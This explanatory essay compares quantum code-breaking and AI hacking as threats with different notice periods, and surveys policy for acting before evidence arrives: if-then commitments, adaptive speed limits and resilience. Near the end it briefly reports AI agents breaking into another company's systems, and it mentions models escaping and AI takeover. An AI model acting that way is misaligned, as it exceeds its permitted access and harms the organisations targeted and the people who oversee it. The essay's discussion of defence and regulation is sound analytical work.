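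The value of *z* is uncertain, although the inequality treats it as known. In a survey of 32 experts that Mosca and Marco Piani published in 2024, the average chance of a code-breaking quantum computer within ten years was between 19 and 34 percent, depending on how one interprets the answers. The US government estimated that year that moving its civilian systems would cost about $7.1 billion by 2035. By the cost-loss rule, that is worth paying at a 19 percent chance if it averts a loss of more than about $37 billion, and losing a decade of a government's secrets seems likely to cost more than that.

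### The machine keeps getting smaller

Qubits make frequent errors, so a useful machine needs many physical qubits for each reliable one. In 2019 Craig Gidney and Martin Ekerå estimated that 20 million physical qubits could break a standard RSA key in eight hours. In 2025 Gidney lowered the estimate to under one million, running for less than a week. He assumed hardware of the same quality as before, so the reduction came from better methods and a longer run. In February 2026 the start-up Iceberg Quantum published a design with fewer than 100,000 qubits. It needs links between distant qubits, which are harder to build than the simple grid Gidney assumed.

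Existing machines are far smaller. Google's Willow chip, announced in December 2024, has 105 qubits. But *z* can fall a lot without better hardware. Suppose the largest machine has 1,000 good enough qubits and the number doubles every two years. It would take 29 years to reach 20 million, 20 years to reach one million and 13 years to reach 100,000. A lab that relied on the 2019 estimate would have lost more than half its time by 2026, only because new papers lowered the number of qubits needed.

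Public warnings may also become less informative. In March 2026, Google researchers estimated that a quantum computer with fewer than 500,000 qubits could break elliptic-curve cryptography in minutes. They withheld the details but published a mathematical proof that they had them. Governments with their own quantum programmes may not publish anything.

### The replacement exists, but people have to install it

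NIST, the US standards institute, asked cryptographers in 2016 for replacements for encryption that quantum computers could break, and published the first three standards in August 2024. The long evaluation was worthwhile because it gave researchers time to find weaknesses. In 2022 they broke SIKE, one of the later candidates, in about an hour on an ordinary computer. Partly for this reason, many systems now combine a new method with an old one, so that an attacker has to break both.

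NIST's November 2024 draft plan would discourage the usual strengths of RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography after 2030 and forbid them in federal systems after 2035. Google has set itself a deadline of 2029. If the whole transition finishes in 2035, it will have taken 19 years from the first request.

The most urgent part, quantum-safe key agreement, is going fairly well. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of the world's web traffic, reported that it covered 52 percent of the human traffic Cloudflare handled by December 2025, up from 29 percent at the start of that year. Much of this happened because Cloudflare and a few browser makers switched it on for everybody. The security company F5 found in June 2025 that only 8.6 percent of the million most popular websites supported it. The two figures are compatible because most people visit a small number of very large sites, but F5's is a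 better guide to how many organisations have acted. Neither figure covers digital signatures, which websites had hardly begun to replace, or the private networks of banks, hospitals and factories.

### Project Glasswing

The notice was much shorter for AI hacking. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would not release its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the general public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes the model as better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws, and predicts that such capabilities will soon spread, perhaps to developers less committed to using them safely. Anthropic gave the model to eleven large partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software, for use in defence, with up to $100 million in free credits. Anthropic believed the capability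 was coming anyway, and took this as a reason to hold the model back and prepare.

The model had already found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. By 2 June, the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). The company then invited about 150 more organisations to join, many of them in power, water and healthcare.

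Fixing the flaws was slower. At the launch, Anthropic said that more than 99 percent of the flaws it had found were still unpatched. That figure is weak evidence of how fast patching would eventually go, because maintainers had only just heard about most of the flaws. But in June Anthropic still called checking, disclosing and patching flaws the bottleneck, and said it would shift its help from finding them to fixing them.

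### How big was the jump?

Some sceptics thought Anthropic had exaggerated Mythos Preview's hacking abilities. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, reviews the public evidence and separates two skills that the announcement had treated as one, finding a flaw and working out how to exploit it. Based on about fifteen tests, mostly of exploiting flaws, Epoch AI estimates that Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the previous trend, with a 90 percent interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released soon afterwards, was about 3 months ahead.

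The gain in finding flaws is harder to judge. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws exceeded the 2025 average by 142 percent in April and 262 percent in May. But the partners had also begun spending far more on the search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws for the same money. The volunteers who maintain curl, a heavily checked piece of software, had already used other AI tools on it. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that the model's practical advantage in finding flaws was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and better judged which flaws mattered. That still saves a lot of work when people have to check every report.

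### How much time did withholding gain?

OpenAI nearly matched Mythos Preview within a month. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on a simulated break-in to a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview completed it in 3 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 2, a difference too small to mean much. OpenAI can refuse dangerous requests and close accounts. Nobody can do either with an open-weight model, so defenders' head start over criminals in general depends mainly on how far open-weight models lag behind the leading ones.

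AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that leading open-weight models lag the frontier by 4 to 7 months in hacking ability, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, using a different set of tests, reports a lag of 6 to 7 months as of October 2026.

NIST reports that Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, achieved the most serious kind of exploit on none of 41 tasks in government tests, while the leading models averaged 20. Moonshot then improved the model. According to Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), the company says it deliberately reduced the new version's ability to write working exploits before releasing the files. Even so, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that it did about as well as Anthropic's June model on three new simulated networks,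 though neither model completed the hardest one. Moonshot released the files in November, so the lag on this test was about five months, well within AISI's earlier range.

Claude Mythos 5 is modestly stronger than Mythos Preview, so anyone could probably run something close to the April model by November at the latest. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert suggests an earlier date. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), he repeats his view that GLM-5.3, another Chinese open-weight model, had crossed the threshold by about September. The head start over people who depend on open-weight models was therefore roughly five to seven months. It was shorter over anyone who could get round another company's safeguards, and possibly over governments with good models of their own.

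That leaves little time for so much work. Counted from April, AISI's range put the arrival of an equivalent open-weight model between August and November. Starting in June, maintainers would have had to fix between 2,000 and 5,000 flaws a month to finish the first 10,000 before then, and users would still have had to install the fixes.

### What happened in October 2026

On the evening of 20 October, the maintainers of PHP, a programming language that runs nearly 70 percent of websites, warned of two critical flaws and told users to prepare for an update, which came out the next day. *PHP2Shell* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that they scheduled the emergency fixes after news of the flaws leaked. Attackers could use the flaws to take over a web server without a password. *Widespread PHP Flaw May Cause Many Site Outages Today* (Krebs, 2026) reports that at least one of the flaws was in every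 version of PHP from the past decade.

Most of the visible disruption was precautionary. *Hundreds of websites taken offline as concern grows over two PHP vulnerabilities* (Greig, 2026) reports warnings from dozens of government agencies. The Dutch government took down DigiD, which people use to log in to public services, and the UK, Finland and France also suspended some services. The Dutch outages did not show that anyone had hacked those services, as *PHP security flaws force a global reckoning over website shutdowns* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) points out.

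Reports of attacks conflicted at first. Krebs wrote on the first day that attackers were already exploiting the flaws, while a security researcher told Greig that he had seen attempts but no successes. Better evidence came on 24 October, when attackers got into decoy servers that the researcher Adel Karimi had set up to record attacks. Two days later the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, listed both flaws as exploited and gave federal agencies until 29 October to fix them. Constantin (2026) adds in *PHP2Shell flaws exploited* that Karimi's servers had a configuration that made the attack easier, and that CISA named no victims. The Israeli security company Dream said that attackers had taken over 25 servers, some of them linked to the US government. Some break-ins very likely happened, but the public evidence from October does not show mass damage.

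PHP was not the only software affected. GitLab, a service that programmers use to store and build software, had to fix two flaws of maximum severity that month. eSecurity Planet's *GitLab Patches Second 10.0 RCE Flaw in October, Forcing Another Security Update* (2026) warns customers that the first update did not protect them from the second flaw. Silcock's *Is this the new cyber normal?* (2026) lists eight separate problems from about a week, including Linux flaws that somebody posted in the wrong group chat. People began to call the month "Black October".

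### Did the head start help?

Early work by defenders clearly helped PHP. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* describes two months of preparation with PHP's maintainers, Cloudflare and others. The security company Calif had found one of two flaws with an OpenAI model, and another company, Wiz, independently found both. Cloudflare had filters ready to block some attacks on its customers' sites within hours of the warning. Without this work, people might have learned of the flaws from an attacker, before a fix was available.

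*PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reports OpenAI's claim that AI found the flaw before attackers did. That is plausible, since nobody has reported earlier attacks, although a careful spy could have used a flaw this old unnoticed. Two groups of defenders found the flaw independently, which suggests that attackers with similar models would soon have found it too.

It is less clear how much credit Project Glasswing deserves for this. The people named as finding the PHP flaws used an OpenAI model or worked at Wiz, and they found the flaws months after the project began. Anthropic's partners had been searching other important code since April, but critical flaws remained in software behind most of the web. The case supports giving defenders good models early, but it also shows that they still had a lot of code to search.

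AI was part of the danger as well. The flaws had existed for decades, and Wiz thought that turning them into a working attack was at the edge of what human researchers could do. According to *AI uncovers massive flaw in web's foundational code* (Sabin, 2026), defenders used to rely on the gap between a flaw existing and somebody being able to exploit it, and that gap is closing.

Lambert had argued a few weeks earlier that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos Preview had leaked in April, because little changed after GLM-5.3 came out. By the end of October he largely stood by this but was nervous about it, and he conceded that "fine" understated the disruption. The preparedness paradox also applies to his argument. Defenders had been fixing flaws for months before GLM-5.3 came out, so the fact that little changed afterward is weak evidence about what would have happened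 in April.

An invented example shows how a head start can help defenders fix a single flaw before attackers find it. Suppose the hazard rate for finding the flaw is 10 percent a month for defenders and 5 percent for attackers, and it takes three months to write a fix and get users to install it. If both sides start together, attackers find the flaw before the fix is in place 43 percent of the time. If defenders start six months earlier, this falls to 25 percent.

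Doubling the amount of searching by defenders would cut it further, to 11 percent, if fixes still take three months. If the extra reports overwhelm the maintainers and each fix takes six months, the figure would be 20 percent, and most of the benefit of the extra searching would be lost. This is why the bottleneck Anthropic described matters so much.

AI can write fixes too. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* reports that one automated run, costing $1.2 million, found and confirmed 948 flaws in Linux and drafted patches for them, at about $1,270 per flaw. Maintainers still have to review such patches, and users have to install them. Attackers can also use a published fix to locate the flaw. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3 turned Firefox fixes into working exploits before users had received the fixes, for about $1,000 per release. Slow installation is therefore much more dangerous than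 it used to be.

### Years of notice and months of notice

| | Quantum code-breaking | AI hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Notice so far | More than 30 years since Shor's result | Five to seven months from Mythos Preview to similar open-weight models |
| The fix | Published in 2024 | Unknown until somebody finds the flaw |
| Main work left | Installing it | Finding, fixing and installing, again and again |
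| Harm before the capability arrives | Yes, to data that people copy now | None |

A published fix makes quantum preparation much easier to plan. An organisation can list its systems, work out how long each will take to change, and start with those holding secrets that must be kept the longest. But the work lacks urgency, because an executive who puts it off for a year will probably see nothing go wrong that year, and the people whose records a spy has stored may not find out for decades.

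For AI hacking, nobody could have written the PHP fix in 2025, because nobody is known to have recognised the danger. But owners could have shortened the last stage in advance. The PHP project no longer updates version 8.1 or anything older, so people who had put off upgrading had to move to a newer version before they could get the October fix. Owners don't need to know about a particular flaw to upgrade on time, turn on automatic updates, remove software they don't use, or keep backups that an intruder can't reach. These precautions work against flaws that nobody has found yet, much as South Korea's testing rule worked for a disease that nobody had identified.

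Some of the same work helps with both threats. A company needs to know what software it runs, and be able to change it without breaking anything, both to replace its encryption and to install an urgent patch. It may also have to replace its encryption more than once. If somebody broke one of the new standards as suddenly as researchers broke SIKE, companies that had taken ten years to replace their encryption the first time would have to do it again in weeks.

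## What rules can be made before the evidence is in?

Software owners can take these precautions on their own. Governments also have to decide what to require of the people who build a capability, often before anyone knows what harm it will do. David Collingridge, who studied technology policy at Aston University in Britain, explained why this is hard in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily, but they can't foresee its harms. By the time they can see the harms, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

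One of his examples was lead in petrol. Some doctors warned about it in the 1920s, when companies first added it to fuel, but they couldn't prove that the small amounts in exhaust fumes did harm. Car makers designed engines that needed leaded petrol and refiners built plants to supply it, so removing the lead later meant changing both. The last country to sell leaded petrol for cars stopped in 2021.

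Collingridge doubted that better forecasting would help much, and he wanted people to choose technologies and policies that would be easy to correct if they proved to be mistakes. This is good advice for a power station but hard to follow for a capability that people can copy. A developer can withdraw a model that runs only on its own computers, but once other people have downloaded a model's weights, nobody can recall every copy.

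### The precautionary principle

At a UN summit in Rio de Janeiro in 1992, governments agreed that a "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. This is the weak version of the precautionary principle. It fits the cost-loss rule, under which cheap protection can be worth buying even when the threat is unlikely. But it rules out only one excuse for doing nothing, and gives no guidance on how much to spend or on which threats.

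Strong versions of the precautionary principle put the burden of proof on whoever wants to do something new. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) describes the most extreme version, which prohibits anything that might endanger the public until its proponent proves it safe. Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that such a principle forbids every course of action, including precautions. If officials block a nuclear power station because it might leak, people may burn more coal, and coal smoke also kills people.

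The philosopher Daniel Steel replied that officials should judge a precaution by the same standards of harm and evidence as the danger it is meant to prevent, and reject it if the principle would forbid it too. Suppose they act whenever there is some evidence that a product could kill a thousand people. If there is similar evidence that a ban could kill a thousand, the ban also fails the test, and they have to look for another measure, such as a filter. This makes the principle consistent, but there may be no measure that passes.

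Others would keep the strong principle only for catastrophes. Winter and Bullock accept this reasoning but doubt it settles much about AI, because powerful AI might also prevent a catastrophe, such as a pandemic. If both building AI and not building it could end in disaster, officials need at least rough probabilities to choose between them. Winter and Bullock add that research would almost certainly continue in authoritarian states, though that alone doesn't make restraint useless.

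### How much evidence should a rule need?

The second *International AI Safety Report* (February 2026), which more than 100 independent experts helped to write, calls the AI version of this problem the "evidence dilemma". AI systems gain new abilities quickly, while evidence about their risks is slow to arrive and hard to assess. As One Giant Leap's *The AI evidence dilemma* summarises it, governments can't always wait for perfect evidence, but acting without enough is risky too.

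Some evidence about an AI tool can be gathered only by using it. *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 Knight First Amendment Institute essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, gives the example of a tool that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in its developer's tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases. A regulator who relied on those tests would have approved the tool, and a ban on all use until it was proven would have kept anyone from finding the problem. A small trial in a few hospitals, with doctors checking the results, could have revealed the problem at little risk.

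In *Advancing Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (*Science*, 2025), Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argue that policy should be guided by evidence and should also produce more of it. They propose encouraging companies to test models before release and disclose their safety practices, and legally protecting outside researchers who look for flaws.

Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell (2025) warn in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that demanding evidence can become a way to delay regulation. Tobacco companies, for example, called for more research for decades while people kept smoking. The danger is greater when the companies a rule would bind also hold most of the evidence for it. The paper lists 15 goals for rules that would help produce evidence, such as model registration, outside risk assessments and incident reports.

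The two groups therefore agree about a good deal, including that governments should make companies more open before anyone has proved that their products are dangerous. This makes sense because a cheaper rule needs less evidence to justify it. Suppose AI might cause a $10 billion loss. A reporting rule that costs $10 million and would prevent a tenth of the loss is worth having if the threat has more than a 1 percent chance of being real. A ban that costs $5 billion and would prevent all of the loss needs a chance above 50 percent. Requiring the same proof for both would delay even the reporting rule until late.

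### Deciding now what to do later

Holden Karnofsky, who later joined Anthropic, suggested in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) how people who disagree about the danger might still agree on a rule. A company or government names a dangerous capability and promises in advance what it will do if a model has it. In one of his examples, if a developer finds that its model could guide a novice through making a weapon of mass destruction, it must make sure that users can't easily get such help. Someone who thinks no model will ever reach that point should expect the promise to be almost no burden.

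The promised safeguard has to be ready by the time the model reaches the dangerous level of ability. Suppose the safeguard takes a year to build and the ability doubles every four months. The developer has to start work when the model has an eighth of the dangerous ability. If a new model jumps seven months ahead of the trend, as Epoch AI estimated for Mythos Preview's hacking, only five of the twelve months are left. The developer must pause for seven months or break its promise. An if-then commitment can therefore include an implicit promise to pause that nobody notices until the condition is met.

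People also have to agree on whether the condition has been met. In 2026 the Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, looked for signs that AI was speeding up its own development. Anthropic's tests suggested that its newest models had moved to a faster trend, while Epoch AI's independent tests showed no recent acceleration as of August. A rule that applied "if progress accelerates" would have been in force by Anthropic's measure but not by Epoch's. Anthropic had the same trouble with its own thresholds when its biology tests gave ambiguous results.

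A precise condition can go out of date. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that covered only models costing more than $100 million to train, but the governor vetoed it. Winter and Bullock point out that months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model built on a base model whose final training run had apparently cost less than $6 million. They would let a regulator update such definitions, because a legislature may need many months to amend a law. But then companies can't be sure whom the rule will cover next year, and voters have less control over it.

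At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish thresholds at which AI risks would become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds. Some have since acted on such commitments. In May 2025, Anthropic put stricter safeguards on a new model because it couldn't rule out that the model would help people make biological weapons, and OpenAI did much the same two months later.

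But companies have also weakened their promises. In April 2025, OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, and in 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause even if its rivals did not. So far, companies have mostly kept the promises that let them keep selling their models and loosened the ones that could make them stop. A law could bind every company in a country to the same condition. Companies could then no longer use domestic rivals as an excuse, though they could still point to foreign ones.

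### Getting ready to regulate

Winter and Bullock would have governments avoid heavy regulation for now and build up their ability to regulate well later, which they call "radical optionality". They start from four assumptions:

- AI as important as the Industrial Revolution could arrive within ten years.
- Nobody knows what it will be able to do or how best to govern it.
- A technology with such military importance will need some government oversight.
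- Building the institutions to provide that oversight will take years.

The last assumption concerns how government's own warning time compares with its preparation time. An agency that waits until the danger is obvious to start hiring experts may go another year or two without anyone who can evaluate a company's safety report.

They recommend that companies report to the government on their most advanced models, that outside auditors check the reports, and that the law protect employees who reveal dangers. Governments should also test models themselves, help companies protect their secrets from foreign spies, and pay enough to hire good people. None of this has to slow companies down much. A reporting rule that the Biden administration proposed and its successor abandoned would have required about five companies to each send the government one email every few months.

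This advice comes partly from the poor record of rules for technologies that officials didn't yet understand. In 1992 the US Congress passed a law on home recording of music, and personal computers soon made most of it obsolete. Winter and Bullock think the government's hands-off approach to the early internet has aged better.

They go too far when they say that governments should spend an almost unlimited amount on preparation. They argue that a measure with a 95 percent chance of being useless would still be justified a thousand times over, because there is a 5 percent chance that it would help with the most important invention in history. But whether the measure is justified also depends on how much it would help. If it costs $1 billion, it has to bring at least $20 billion in benefits when it works. Some measures would easily pass that test, but a government with a limited number of AI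 experts still has to choose where to put them.

Agencies with more power may also use it badly. Winter and Bullock would rely on elected politicians to supervise them, and they left wider emergency powers off their list. They thought the US government appeared to be using powers meant for wartime and foreign adversaries to punish Anthropic over a contract dispute. Yet a government might need such powers in a real emergency. Later in 2026, the government used export controls to make Anthropic suspend two models, before it had paid for much of the expertise needed to judge when to stop a company. IFP was still asking Congress for a proper budget for CAISI, the US agency that tests AI models.

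A well-prepared government might also find it too late to act. *The Closing Window* (2026) analyses how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, for instance because the necessary hardware spreads or better algorithms make AI easier to build. Suppose building a powerful model takes 100,000 special chips today and better algorithms halve that number every year. After seven years, fewer than 800 would be enough, and inspectors would have far more places to search. Keeping the option to act may therefore require some early limits on what spreads, which could burden companies more than reporting does.

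### Measures that few people would regret

IFP starts from the July 2026 letter in which AI company employees asked the government to prepare for pacing. It finds the risks plausible but hard to measure, and proposes five tests for anything the government does now. A measure should:

1. target only AI development that could do serious and irreversible harm;
2. not slow the spread of existing AI, or slow it as little as possible;
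3. cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if the feared risks prove unlikely;
4. not put careful companies and countries at a disadvantage;
5. not create a regulator that somebody is likely to misuse.

Its 23 recommendations include better defences against hacking and disease, technology for checking what other countries' data centres are doing, and at least $84 million a year for CAISI. Disease surveillance would be useful even if AI never helped anyone make a virus.

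IFP also proposes an if-then form of pacing. Experts would decide in advance which kinds of automated AI research are too dangerous. If a company began doing research of those kinds, the government would encourage it to move computers and staff to safety research or to getting existing AI into wider use. IFP thinks AI could still improve much faster under such a rule than it does today.

Several of its recommendations would tighten controls on exports of chips and chip-making machines, to extend the American lead. These controls fit the third test less well than disease surveillance does. American companies lose sales whether or not the danger is real, and China may see the controls as an attempt to hold it back and become less willing to cooperate. Whether people would regret such a measure depends on their view of the race with China, which is itself in dispute.

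Measures that few would regret are the right place to start, but choosing only those can also leave a country badly protected against likely threats. Suppose a threat has a 50 percent chance of being real and would cause a loss of 30. One measure costs 1 and prevents a loss of 3, so its average net benefit is 0.5. Another costs 10 and prevents the whole loss, so its average net benefit is 5. The cheaper measure is easier to defend after a false alarm, but it leaves nine tenths of the damage if the threat is real.

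### A speed limit that follows the evidence

In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) study how a regulator should limit a technology while evidence about it is still coming in. People can learn about the technology by using it on a larger scale, which is risky because they can't undo the expansion, or by waiting, which delays the benefits. A firm decides how far to expand at each date. It is more willing to take risks than the public is, because it keeps more of the gains or suffers less of the harm, and it may know things the regulator doesn't.

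Suppose a technology is equally likely to be harmless or harmful, and a study will settle the question in a year. If it is harmless, the public gains $10 million a year at small scale and $100 million at full scale. If it is harmful, the public loses $4 million a year at small scale and $200 million at full scale. The firm gets the same gains but bears only a fifth of the losses. The table gives the expected results over two years.

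| First-year choice | Public | Firm |
|---|---|---|
| Full scale at once | Loses $100 million | Gains $60 million |
| Small scale, then expand if harmless | Gains $51 million | Gains $54 million |
| Wait a year, then decide | Gains $50 million | Gains $50 million |

Without regulation, the firm would go to full scale at once. The regulator should therefore allow only small scale in the first year, and raise the limit if the study's results are good. Under this rule, an adaptive speed limit, the regulator works out how fast it would expand the technology if the choice were its own, given what it knows, and makes that the maximum. The firm can expand more slowly without a penalty.

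Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other rule in their model does better in the worst case, whatever the firm secretly knows and however much more willing it is than the public to take risks. The worst case for the public is a firm that knows nothing extra and goes as fast as the limit allows, which gives the result the regulator would have chosen. If a firm goes more slowly, it probably has bad news about the technology. Because the firm is less cautious than the public, news that makes the firm slow down should make the public want to slow down too. For example, a firm that knows the technology is harmful would stay out and save the public $8 million.

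Of the rules with this guarantee, the limit is also the only one the regulator would never have reason to rewrite, at least if the technology can grow only in a finite number of steps. That matters because a company may ignore a rule if it expects the government to give in. The results still hold if waiting also gives people time to make a harmful technology safe.

If the firm already knows that the technology is harmless, the limit that provides this guarantee costs the public $90 million in the first year. The regulator can't avoid this cost by asking the firm whether the technology is harmless, since a firm with no evidence would also say it is. If the firm could prove to outside evaluators that it is harmless, the regulator would have a reason to raise the limit sooner.

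The model has only one regulator and one firm. If a foreign company took the same technology to full scale in the first year, the public might suffer the large harm anyway. Koh and Sanguanmoo also leave open where to set the limit, who should decide and how to enforce it. In June 2026 they thought the world might still be some distance from needing such a policy, because more powerful AI had not yet caused significant harm. The following month, OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems. An adaptive limit could stop rising after such news, but the model assumes that nobody can reverse the technology, so the limit could not undo what had already happened.

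Some regulators already do something similar on a small scale. *Business and Regulatory Responses to Artificial Intelligence* (2024) recommends the "regulatory sandbox", in which firms try out new products under supervision, as a middle course between recklessness and paralysis. A sandbox works well for a banking app with a thousand customers, but less well for a model that could escape or be stolen, because the harm could spread far beyond the trial.

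### Limiting the damage

Unlike all the approaches so far, resilience, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it, doesn't depend on influencing whoever builds the capability. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call it the most neglected defence against AI risks and want to make it central. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they think society can't rely only on making models safe or keeping them out of the wrong hands. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, likewise argues that resilience should be a core part of national AI strategy.

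A hospital with secure backups can recover from an attack whichever model the intruder used. The claim "it's coming anyway" supports this kind of protection best, because backups remain useful even if other developers supply everything a careful developer holds back. Hospitals can also set them up without anyone agreeing on whether a threshold has been crossed.

Kapoor and colleagues think how quickly people and organisations change will limit AI's effects more than AI's capabilities will. If they are right, society has more time to adapt than the pace of AI research suggests. But defenders are slow to change too. A criminal can start using a new model the day it comes out, while a hospital may need months to approve a software update.

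Resilience also helps much less against harm that nobody can recover from. Suppose a country expects ten attacks a year, each costing $1 billion. Halving the damage from each saves $5 billion a year. The country also learns something from every attack, but it would learn nothing useful from a successful AI takeover. IFP adds that in some fields, perhaps including engineered viruses, defenders may be unable to develop and distribute a countermeasure in time. People who think such disasters are likely therefore have good reason to want limits on developers as well.

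### What to leave until later

Governments can't do all of this at once, and better tools may make some of it easier. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) ask which problems people should work on now and which they should leave to future AI. They expect AI that can replace human researchers to produce a century of technological progress in less than ten years. They argue that if AI will soon make drug discovery much faster, searching for new drugs by hand today has limited value, because it helps only until the AI arrives. They would also leave most work on nanotechnology until later.

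They would start early on problems that arrive before AI can help with them, such as a small group using AI to seize power, and on work that takes time AI can't shorten. Suppose a problem needs four years of negotiation followed by two years of research, and in four years AI will make research, but not negotiation, ten times faster. People who wait until then to start would finish 8.2 years from now, while people who begin negotiating today and leave only the research until then would finish in 4.2 years.

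Some agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will win. The United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20 percent of the world's future power and resources to a 20 percent chance of having everything, so they could agree now to share, whoever builds superintelligence first. Once one of them had won, it would have no reason to sign such an agreement. It might also have little reason to keep one it had signed earlier, so the two countries would need a way to enforce it.

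A commenter in the EA Forum discussion of *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* objects that all this assumes people can align or control superintelligence, which nobody has shown to be possible. The objection is strongest against leaving problems for AI to solve, because an AI that people can't trust might solve them badly or not at all. It is weaker against the early work, such as MacAskill and Moorhouse's suggestion to agree in advance on a clear sign that AI has begun to accelerate progress dramatically, in case each step seems too small to cause alarm. Governments would need such a sign even more if the AI proved impossible to control.
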